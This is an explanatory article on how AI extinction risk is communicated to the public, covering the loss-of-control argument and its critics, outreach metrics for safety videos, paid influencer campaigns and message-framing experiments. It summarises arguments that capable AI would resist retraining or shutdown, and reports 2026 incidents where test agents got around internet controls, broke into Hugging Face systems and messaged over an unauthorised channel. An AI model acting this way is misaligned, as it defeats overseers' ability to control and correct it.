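# Public communication of AI risk: reach, repetition and quotation out of context

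## What is being communicated, and to whom

Public communication of AI risk means telling people outside the field that AI could do grave harm, up to human extinction, and publicly debating whether that is true. Researchers, company staff, campaigners and authors issue the warnings, other scientists and commentators dispute them, and journalists report both. For years the argument stayed mostly inside the field. In September 2026 it reached a mass audience within days, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted a warning on X. His post had 164.8 million views by the time Tom's Guide published *How AI 'Could kill us all'*, an explainer for worried readers.

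### Several claims under one name

"AI risk" covers several claims, and a person can accept one and reject another. Immediate harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as fraud, bias, job loss and damage to children. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a public database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI did harm or nearly did. Misuse means that someone sets out to do harm and AI makes it easier. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers turned a system for designing medicines into one that proposed thousands of potential chemical weapons. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off, so it can do harm even if nobody wants it to.

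Extinction, unlike misuse or loss of control, describes how severe an outcome is rather than what causes it. Misuse could in principle lead to extinction, while the harm from a loss of control could fall well short of that. Grey and Segerie therefore classify risks by both cause and severity. On their scale, a catastrophe affects roughly a tenth or more of the world's population but allows for recovery, whereas an existential catastrophe is one from which recovery is impossible. They also include a cause with no single culprit, in which society as a whole adopts AI in a way that may concentrate power among a few people or leave people dependent on machines.

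Existential risk means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People on both sides of the debate use the term loosely. Swoboda and colleagues, who would reserve it for extinction alone, note that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is prominent in warning about AI, appears to treat "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Aidan Gomez, who criticises the warnings, likewise conflates "existential threats" with "long-term risks". Two people can therefore agree that AI risk is serious while one is thinking of cloned voices on the telephone and the other of human extinction.

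### The argument for loss of control

The argument, as Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, starts from the difficulty of writing down everything one wants from a system. King Midas wished that all he touched would turn to gold, and then he could not eat. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged, so a capable system is likely to seek those things whatever its ultimate goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. An AI that can do AI research might also improve itself, with each improvement speeding up the next. When people notice that something is wrong and try to retrain the system or shut it down, it has a reason to resist. By then it may be a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain, and it could foresee whatever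 people try.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the best-known popular version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put more weight on training. According to the Swiss news site Watson's summary in *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, they argue that training shapes how a system behaves but does not determine what it ends up aiming at. Their favourite comparison is with evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes by giving them sexual desire, until humans invented contraception. A system that behaves well in training may likewise aim at something else once its surroundings change. This version of the argument does not require sudden self-improvement, only steady progress past human ability.

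### Why critics reject it

Some critics deny the premises. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has said she does not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The science writer Adam Becker, in a review of the book recounted by yomoyomo (2026) in *触媒としての人工知能*, finds "superintelligence" too vague to support the argument, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares project a billionaire's appetite for power and resources onto machines. Yudkowsky answers that intelligence and goodwill are separate properties, so a system can gain intelligence without gaining goodwill. It is hard to see what observation would settle this before a superintelligence exists. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make this complaint in their essay "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", which 80,000 Hours lists among the critiques in *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*.

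Others accept the premises for the sake of argument and say that people would have many chances to intervene. They argue that an AI would depend on humans for electricity and chips until somebody had automated the whole economy, and that somebody would have to give it access to weapons. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues take seriously the chances to intervene before a superintelligence exists, but think little of the later ones, since it could manipulate the people meant to stop it. Pinker's advice is closer to the position of Yudkowsky and Soares than either side tends to admit. Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame, for *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), that the first word of his title is "if". Pinker disagrees with the two about whether companies and governments will refrain from building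 it without a great deal of pressure.

A third group objects less to the argument than to the attention it gets. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks now, and the researcher Timnit Gebru has called the existential warnings a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues looked for the diversion and found little of it. California's governor, for instance, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some trade-offs are likely. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks.)

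The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers *Nature* differently. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it, so the burden of proof falls on those who would dismiss the risk. Applied without limit, that rule would forbid almost anything for which someone can imagine a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities here are far from tiny. But they come from the experts whose judgement the critics dispute, so his rule can justify working on the question but can't establish how large the risk is.

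A milder objection is that the real danger lies in human carelessness, malice and gullibility, and that dealing with these would also take care of the other risks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if every accident with a technology counts as a human failing, the claim is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

### Terms for what happens to a message

Suppose a researcher tells a television interviewer that there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2040 if companies build superintelligence without regulation, and she explains why. Her 10% is a p(doom), a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Another guest's 10% may not be comparable, because he may mean the collapse of civilisation and give no date or condition. Scribner (2026) noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers mean literal extinction and others mean a loss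 of control over society.

If two million people have the programme on, its reach is two million, whatever they make of it. The next day, one viewer tells a colleague that AI might well kill us if nobody regulates it, and another says that a scientist has proved we will all be dead by 2040. The first account has higher fidelity, meaning that it keeps more of the argument's content. A week later, a pollster measures concern by asking one of these viewers how worried she is about AI, and she answers "very". If the pollster had instead asked her to name the country's most important problems, she might have said rents and hospitals and never mentioned AI. Salience is how high an issue ranks in answers to that kind of question, and it can stay low while concern is high.

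### Who is listening, and what they can do

Kirkus Reviews listed politicians, chief executives, policymakers and the general public as the target readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Addressing them all in one text is difficult because they have very different powers.

Members of the general public can vote, donate, sign, march and talk to one another. The nonprofit Irreplaceable called a national walkout to "Freeze AI" for 20 October 2026, which the newsletter Obsolete advertised to readers who were already convinced. Few members of the public can check a technical claim, so what they believe depends largely on whom they trust. Journalists can't control the technology, but they decide which sentences everyone else reads and whether to explain them. The Tom's Guide writer's mother had texted to ask why a researcher would say such a thing.

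Legislators and officials can pass laws, spend money, hold hearings and negotiate with other states, but to do so they need a proposal as well as a warning. Soares proposes that the United States and China track advanced AI chips as they would fissile material. When Senator Bernie Sanders travelled to Berkeley to question Yudkowsky, Soares and another forecaster on video, as yomoyomo describes, a member of his staff asked why people could not just turn the AI off. A general audience would ask this too, but a legislator who gets a poor answer may drop a bill.

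Technical people can test the argument, change what they work on, refuse or resign. Coxon ended his post with an appeal to researchers at the AI companies. Some had already acted together at the end of July 2026, when more than 1,000 technology employees, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called on Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

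### From the pause letter to September 2026

The warnings entered general news in March 2023 through an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, when it had over 1,100 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the count later reached 31,810. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They raised propaganda, automated jobs and loss of control of civilisation in a single paragraph, which let people with quite different worries sign the same letter. By 31 March the institute was correcting a misreading, explaining in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it did not want to ban AI research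 in general or products already on the market.

The Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 addressed only the worst case. Its single sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and proposed no measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), of 30 May, listed among the signers Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 names. The organisers kept the statement short deliberately because, as DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they thought people found it hard to voice the most severe risks and wanted to make it easier. The presence of so many executives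 immediately drew suspicion, and the Los Angeles Times, in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads. In its release-day announcement (2025), MIRI offered discussion questions and help for reading groups. The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book nonfiction list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) listed Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Bengio among the book's admirers and recalled that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress.

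Reviewers disagreed about the book. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, noted that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but added that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. Kraus (2025) stated his verdict in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who were hostile to the book, had complained that the safety community offered no standard argument to answer. In the text reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, they granted that the book came closest to one.

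In summer 2026, the next news was incident reports from the companies themselves. In OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July and in August called it a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*). *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that outside investigators found about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised channel to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Anthropic then searched its own test records and initially found three break-ins by its Claude models.

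These episodes let people who warn of loss of control point to agents that had gone beyond what their developers intended. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that critics blamed lax security at the companies. Both readings could be true, and neither establishes whether a future system could resist a determined attempt to shut it down.

On 8 September 2026, Coxon published his post. Evan Hubinger, a team leader still at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. The Hindustan Times article *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* included both the post and the reply. Television and newspaper interviews followed.

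Anyone who wants to warn the public, answer a warning or report on one then has these questions to settle:

1. Which audience matters for the purpose, and how much of the message did it actually take in?
2. Should the message lead with extinction or with a harm nearer to hand, and who should deliver it?
3. Is it wise to state a probability, and what has to go with the number?
4. How should a speaker handle an interviewer who is sceptical, or an opponent on a stage?
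5. What will remain of the reasoning once somebody has cut a clip or a headline out of it?
6. Does repetition make people believe a claim, or tire of it?
7. What do legislators and officials need that a general audience does not?
8. How can anyone tell whether opinion has changed, and whether the message changed it?

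## Choosing an audience and measuring reach

Reach is the easiest thing to find out about a message, because platforms display view counts. Coxon's post had many times the views of a very similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike, which drew 6.1 million in May 2024, according to Fortune (2026). But a view shows only that a post appeared on a screen. The viewer may have read every word or scrolled past, and the same person may be counted more than once.

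Michaël Trazzi, who interviews AI researchers on YouTube and posts clips on TikTok, reported that his most-viewed clip had 1.4 million views. TikTok's statistics indicated that 15.5% of viewers, about 217,000, watched all of it, and some 11,000 people followed his account. Someone applying for funding could cite any of these numbers as the clip's reach. Publishers can also buy views through advertising. Trazzi looks for this by comparing likes with views. A video with 50 likes on 20,000 views has a ratio of 0.25%, which he estimates is 20 to 40 times too low for one that people found by themselves.

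### Viewer-minutes per dollar

Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a more demanding unit and applied it to about ten video channels. Austin is Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects. Some of its most popular projects were videos, and Abramovitch and Austin wanted better estimates of what the money achieved. Their formula is:

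quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing the result by the cost gives a figure per dollar. The first three terms make up plain viewer-minutes, and the other three are judgements.

Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population scores 1, and people with more influence or money, or at a turning point in their careers, score higher. An audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion. Qf, which Abramovitch and Austin call fidelity, combines how well a video conveys its message with how important that message is. An average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, scores 1. If a rater would exchange four minutes of another video for one minute of Miles's, the other video scores a quarter. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the rater agrees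 with the message, so someone who wants AI to speed up and someone who wants it to stop could get results with opposite signs for the same video.

Abramovitch collected video views and lengths with a script. He used creators' own data where they provided it and otherwise assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average, a figure he took from conversations with creators. He counted the value of unpaid work as a cost and deducted income from advertising and sponsors.

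To judge audiences, Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Miles's audience got a 12, and that of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, got a 4. Trazzi objected that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest. Abramovitch had found nearly all his respondents at a San Francisco venue called Mox and a local social evening. He granted that this introduced a bias, but said he most wanted to reach people who could go into technical research. That choice is defensible for a funder who needs more researchers, but a campaigner trying to persuade voters in Ohio would need different scores and might well rank the channels differently.

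The judgements also strongly affect the result. Abramovitch's three scores multiplied to 12 for Miles and 0.1 for Trazzi's TikTok clips, so one minute of Miles counted as much as two hours of the clips.

### The rankings and their errors

AI Species and the podcast *Cognitive Revolution*, which both earn money from their content, ranked highest for quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, along with well-produced videos of five to thirty minutes. Good channels yielded 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar, and Trazzi's clips were listed at 18. Rational Animations had the most views but ranked eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined. The debate show *Doom Debates* ranked third from the bottom.

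Michael Dickens, a commenter, recalculated the ranking without the quality scores. The last column below is the geometric mean of views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar, each divided by its average across channels.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Views and minutes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| AI Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| Future of Life Institute podcast | 35 | 1.06 |
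| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Trazzi's clips are far ahead on views but fall to fifth place when minutes are also counted. Miles, whose audience Abramovitch rated highly, is near the bottom in both columns.

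Several of the underlying numbers were wrong or disputed. Trazzi calculated that his clips had drawn 4.15 million viewer-minutes, or 160 per dollar even using Abramovitch's estimate of his costs. The 17 million views credited to the Future of Life Institute's podcast were for the institute's whole channel, and about 12 million of them came from three films on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. Trazzi estimated that the podcast itself had closer to 1 million. Miles reported 46 million viewer-minutes on his channel instead of 32 million, and grants of about $300,000 instead of costs of $1 million. Including his videos for another channel, Computerphile, he thought the post understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Austin replied that the $1 million had probably included the value of Miles's own time. Some of this is good-faith disagreement about how to count unpaid work,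 but donors can learn little from the ranking if a channel's figure can change tenfold after its creator reads it.

The comparison with other ways to buy attention is more reliable. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 viewer-minutes per dollar, and promoting a video on YouTube about 8. A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement at $8 million for 120 million viewers also comes to about 8, or 24 if an American audience counts triple. None of these figures includes the cost of making the video. The channels' figure of 150 to 300 viewer-minutes per dollar is adjusted for quality, so the comparison is uneven, but the gap is wide enough to remain after a substantial correction.

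The calculation itself is simple enough for anyone to repeat. A commenter tried it on *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, which had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

At a cost of $20,000, that makes 228 per dollar. The $20,000 is the prize the film won, and the commenter did not know whether it covered Shepherd's expenses and time. Trazzi thought she might have spent less than $10,000, which would more than double the result. The share watched is also a guess, so the result is probably somewhere in the hundreds per dollar.

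### When equal attention is not equal

Suppose a one-minute clip gets 10 million views and an hour-long interview gets 200,000. If people watch half the clip and 40% of the interview on average, the totals are nearly equal, at 5 million and 4.8 million viewer-minutes. But the average viewer watches 30 seconds of the clip and 24 minutes of the interview. A researcher can state a conclusion and perhaps one reason for it in 30 seconds. With 24 minutes, she can also explain why a capable system might resist correction, respond to an objection and say what she is unsure of, though viewing time doesn't measure how much of this the interview conveys.

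Whether the clip or the interview is worth more depends on how the value of each minute changes as a person keeps watching. Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute matters far less than the first, and suggested using a logarithm. If a view is worth the natural logarithm of one plus the minutes watched, the clip scores about 4.1 million, more than six times the interview's score of about 640,000. If people need ten unbroken minutes to follow the argument, the clip scores zero. The formula falls between these two cases because it counts every minute equally, and nobody in the discussion had data to show which assumption is right.

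Abramovitch answered that returns do diminish, but slowly. Another commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour; Abramovitch was unsure about that choice but would take the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, pointed to advertising prices as a test of influence. He reported that views of short videos sell for 10 to 100 times less than views of long ones, and that makers of short videos struggle to get their viewers to buy or join anything. He earned about $7 per thousand views on a 40-minute video and $4 on a 10-minute one. Four times the length therefore brought in less than twice the money per view, which seems closer to Dickens's curve than to a straight line. But advertisers pay for customers, and a viewer may buy a product without having understood what the video said about AI.

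### Attention, action and learning

Trazzi's main objection was that watch time is the wrong proxy if the aim is to get people to act. His example was a May 2025 video by the channel Siliconversations, *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*. The trick was to email your representatives through a tool made by ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. The video had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least 2.5 per hundred views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views and, as Trazzi understood from people involved, produced far fewer emails. He attributed the difference to persistence, since the Siliconversations video focused on sending the email throughout, while many others leave a link in the description. He proposed replacing minutes in the formula with the share of viewers who take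 the requested action.

Counting the actions a video prompts favours actions that are quick to take. Trazzi conceded that a video might be the first step in a career change that takes years, which a count of emails would miss. He came to prefer comparing videos only with others that have the same purpose, whether that is introducing newcomers to the subject, prompting an action or informing people already in the field. Abramovitch agreed that a funder wants its money to lead to thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments. He defended minutes watched as an imperfect proxy for engagement, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long. Another commenter doubted that even a good half-hour video makes people act, and thought a short clip was useful because it makes the idea familiar and leads the platform to recommend more on the subject.

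Neither viewer-minutes nor emails measure whether anyone learned anything. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out, when what matters is cases of malaria. Another, Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, complained that YouTube is an advertising medium that measures exposure and provides no data on understanding, so an accurate title for the study would have been about cost per view. At the beginning and end of his own workshops, he asks people how important the AI revolution is. The share who compare it to the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to about 40%. This measures a change of opinion within one session among people who chose to come, and someone could give the "right" answer without being able to explain it. His proposal to build such questions into videos is still sensible and easy to try.

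Abramovitch and Austin accepted much of this. They called the work a first attempt, invited readers to enter their own scores and planned to extend it to books, articles and podcasts. In April 2026, in the discussion under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Austin said Manifund was not preparing any more analyses of this kind. Meanwhile, Mox had used the number to recruit video makers. Under the heading "An opportunity for attention arbitrage", its *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* offers twenty people three months' paid work on the grounds that each dollar yields about 120 viewer-minutes.

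### AI in Context's first two videos

The careers charity 80,000 Hours started the channel AI in Context in 2025, and at the end of that year the channel's team published unusually full accounts of its work. Its first long video dramatised *AI 2027*, a forecast in which companies build superintelligence within a few years. The team had expected that video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. The next long video was about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler".

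| | AI 2027 | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

The first video got roughly 525 viewer-minutes per dollar and the second got 145, in Abramovitch and Austin's units before any quality scores are applied. The average view lasted a little over nine minutes for both. The same team spent about the same money and effort on each video, yet the first result was more than three times the second, which is a reason not to judge a channel by a single success.

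The team attributed the videos' reach to the choice of topic, a story with a strong opening, cinematic filming and the presenter, Aric Floyd. It also kept testing titles and thumbnails after release. The science presenter Hank Green told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice, but this made no visible difference to its views. These are guesses based on two cases, as the team said.

The team acknowledged that it had no good data on who was watching or whether they did anything afterwards. It wanted to ask viewers to do something but had not decided what. It estimated that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. At the low end, the equivalent of one reading hour cost $33 for the first video and $117 for the second, which the team still considered respectable compared with the charity's other programmes. Given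 the hundredfold range in the estimated value of an hour's viewing, the difference between the two videos' costs per hour viewed, $0.11 and $0.39, seems fairly unimportant.

One commenter objected that the *AI 2027* video implied that most experts agree with the forecast and did not make clear how much it rests on its authors' intuitions. Another critic, Matt Reardon, complained that the video did not make an argument. If they are right, viewers spent 84 million minutes watching a story whose reasoning most of them had no chance to assess.

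### Understanding or numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2023 that a simplified message can do harm even when it is true. He imagined someone trying to persuade a friend that AI could soon be immensely powerful and that building it hastily could be disastrous for everyone. The friend has to accept the first claim before the second matters, and the first is easier to grasp. So the friend accepts only that AI is powerful, and concludes that the right country or company must build it first. Karnofsky called this the competition frame, as opposed to the caution frame, in which a race leaves everybody worse off. He wrote that he had seen this happen in several important cases but gave no examples, so outsiders can't check the claim. He worried most about national security officials, who are used to thinking about staying ahead of rivals.

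Adding that AI is dangerous does not solve the problem, because "dangerous" also suggests "powerful". People with only a vague idea of the danger may also relax too early. Suppose AI systems cause some alarming incidents, developers train the bad behaviour away, and the incidents stop. Someone who knows only that AI is risky will take this as good news, without asking whether the systems might have learned to behave well only while people are checking. Karnofsky therefore wanted communicators to use concrete examples to explain how and why AI could come to act against its makers, well enough that listeners could hold their own in a detailed discussion afterwards. He preferred sustained contact with people who already know and trust the speaker to what he called "viral blasts", except for communicators skilled enough to include the subtle points in one.

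One of his own readers pointed out a drawback of this standard. The post explained its concepts by linking to five or ten others, which linked to more. The reader suspected that so much required reading keeps critics out, and it also keeps out most other people.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. It describes a march on AI companies in San Francisco that March, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly earnest men with signs that passers-by could hardly have understood. Legislators can ignore a crowd of that size, however well its members can argue. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, from September 2026, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled long disputes in the field over whether a mass movement would be helpful or destructive, and whether to speak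 to Bernie Sanders or Tucker Carlson. Then the warnings about AI reached a public already angry about data centres, and the two causes merged.

Sun's account is evidence that a mass audience was available and had its own reasons for listening. A person who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill may support a law that slows AI down without having heard of instrumental convergence. That kind of support is enough to pass the law. Karnofsky's worry applies later, when a politician tells her that the country must win the race, or a company announces that it has fixed the problem. The two positions conflict less than their advocates suggest, if a campaign knows which people only need to agree and which will have to make decisions when the facts change.

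### Buying an audience

Campaigners who want a large audience increasingly pay people who already have one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views altogether in 2025 and 2026, whereas a single paid collaboration reached 1.6 million and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that it sponsored reached 1.8 million. Trazzi had complained that if bought views are counted, a channel's cost-effectiveness figure measures the price of advertising. Abramovitch replied that no correction is needed because the costs include the money spent on those views. He is right about cost, but people who choose a video and people who sit through it as an advertisement probably differ in how much they take in.

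Training new creators is another approach. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes an influencer bootcamp whose organisers, one of them a MIRI employee, worked hard to convince participants that they did not have to post about AI at all. The organisers thought people would make better videos if they felt free to be themselves.

The Future of Life Institute has spent $8 million on advertisements in key US states, according to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese commentary hostile to both camps. The advertisements include a mother's account of her child's suicide, used to argue for regulating AI. The physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said in September 2026 that a lobbying group which would not name its funder had offered her a high fee to warn that AI will destroy humanity. The group had already prepared a script, she said, which specified the papers to cite and the fear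 to show. She refused, and the offer left no record of who was behind it.

The other side also pays to reach audiences. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which recounts a WIRED investigation, Build American AI paid creators for cheerful posts about American AI and then for posts about the threat from China. Build American AI is a nonprofit tied to a fundraising network of technology investors and executives. Its campaign uses Karnofsky's competition frame, and Huxiu puts the rate at $5,000 a video. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". Most of the posts gave no sign of payment.

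Ordinary product advertising is larger than any of this. AI platforms spent more than $1 billion on digital advertisements in the United States in 2025, and Microsoft and Google have paid individual creators $400,000 to $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months, according to Mint's *Tech giants offer up to $600,000 to promote AI*. These advertisements promote software and contain little about risk either way. Some creators decline such deals because their followers dislike AI and would hold a sponsorship against them. Followers can't react to the sponsorship of a political message if it is undisclosed, because they take the message for the creator's own opinion.

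## Choosing the message and the speaker

A warning about AI can open with human extinction, or with something people already worry about, such as their jobs or their children. Campaigners who accept the argument that AI could cause extinction disagree about which opening works better, and some critics think that raising extinction at all is harmful because it draws attention away from present harms. Researchers have run experiments on both questions, but they have done much less to find out whether it matters who delivers the warning.

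### Whether extinction headlines distract

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the distraction objection. They ran in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real news headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would not differ between groups.

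Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how far the readers of extinction headlines differed from the control group. The p-values, adjusted for the number of tests, give the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

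| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (p < 0.01) | – | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

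If talk of extinction distracted people, the ratings in the last three rows would fall. Only one did, in May, when readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. That difference narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The larger June experiment used the same question and found a smaller difference in the opposite direction. A critic could still cite the May result but would need to explain why it did not recur a few weeks later.

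People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took the existential outcomes literally, since extinction would also end all employment. Perhaps a ten-point scale leaves no room to rate extinction above other serious harms, or perhaps the respondents didn't really imagine extinction.

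The experiments answer a narrower objection than the one many critics make. Timnit Gebru and the editors of *Nature* were worried about how the press, funders and governments divide their limited time, but participants in these experiments did not have to choose between headlines about bias and headlines about extinction. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument himself, has said publicly that he was wrong. He treats the effect on individuals' opinions and the competition between groups that lobby governments as separate worries. He believes the second has not come true either, because campaigners on present harms and campaigners on extinction have often benefited from each other's work. Swoboda and colleagues' search for diverted policy also produced evidence against the objection, although nobody has run an experiment on a newsroom or a legislature.

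### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction are a poor way to get people to act, even if they don't harm other causes. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the respondent most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and which least likely.

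Jobs was the best-performing theme, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and existential risk came last overall. The abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics, but the paper's results are less uniform. It was worst or second worst for most groups, but ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Researchers use forced choices of this kind because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give everything a high score. But in a forced choice some theme must come last, however persuasive it is. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition without seeing any message, 30% would sign after one about jobs and 20% after one about extinction. Extinction would lose to jobs in nearly every comparison, even though it had doubled the number of signatures. If no message made anybody sign, respondents would still have to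 name a winner. The scores therefore rank the messages by preference but can't show whether any of them had an effect. To learn that, Trippenbach and colleagues would have needed a group that saw no message and an action they could count.

People are also not very good at predicting what would move them. In the focus groups that accompanied the research, participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. A campaign that chose jobs because of the ranking could find that its audience responds by retraining rather than by taking political action. Each theme also had only three messages, so one poor message could noticeably lower a theme's average. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, the middle of the scale.

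Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which runs public campaigns about AI, and a third author works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They believe the existential risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to rank last. But they have a professional interest in concluding that the public needs a different kind of campaign. Their finding about the order of the themes seems believable for the United States in October 2025, and it would be useful for someone without that interest to replicate it.

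### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction might fail to engage people. They admit that they infer all three from research on other subjects, without direct experimental evidence on AI.

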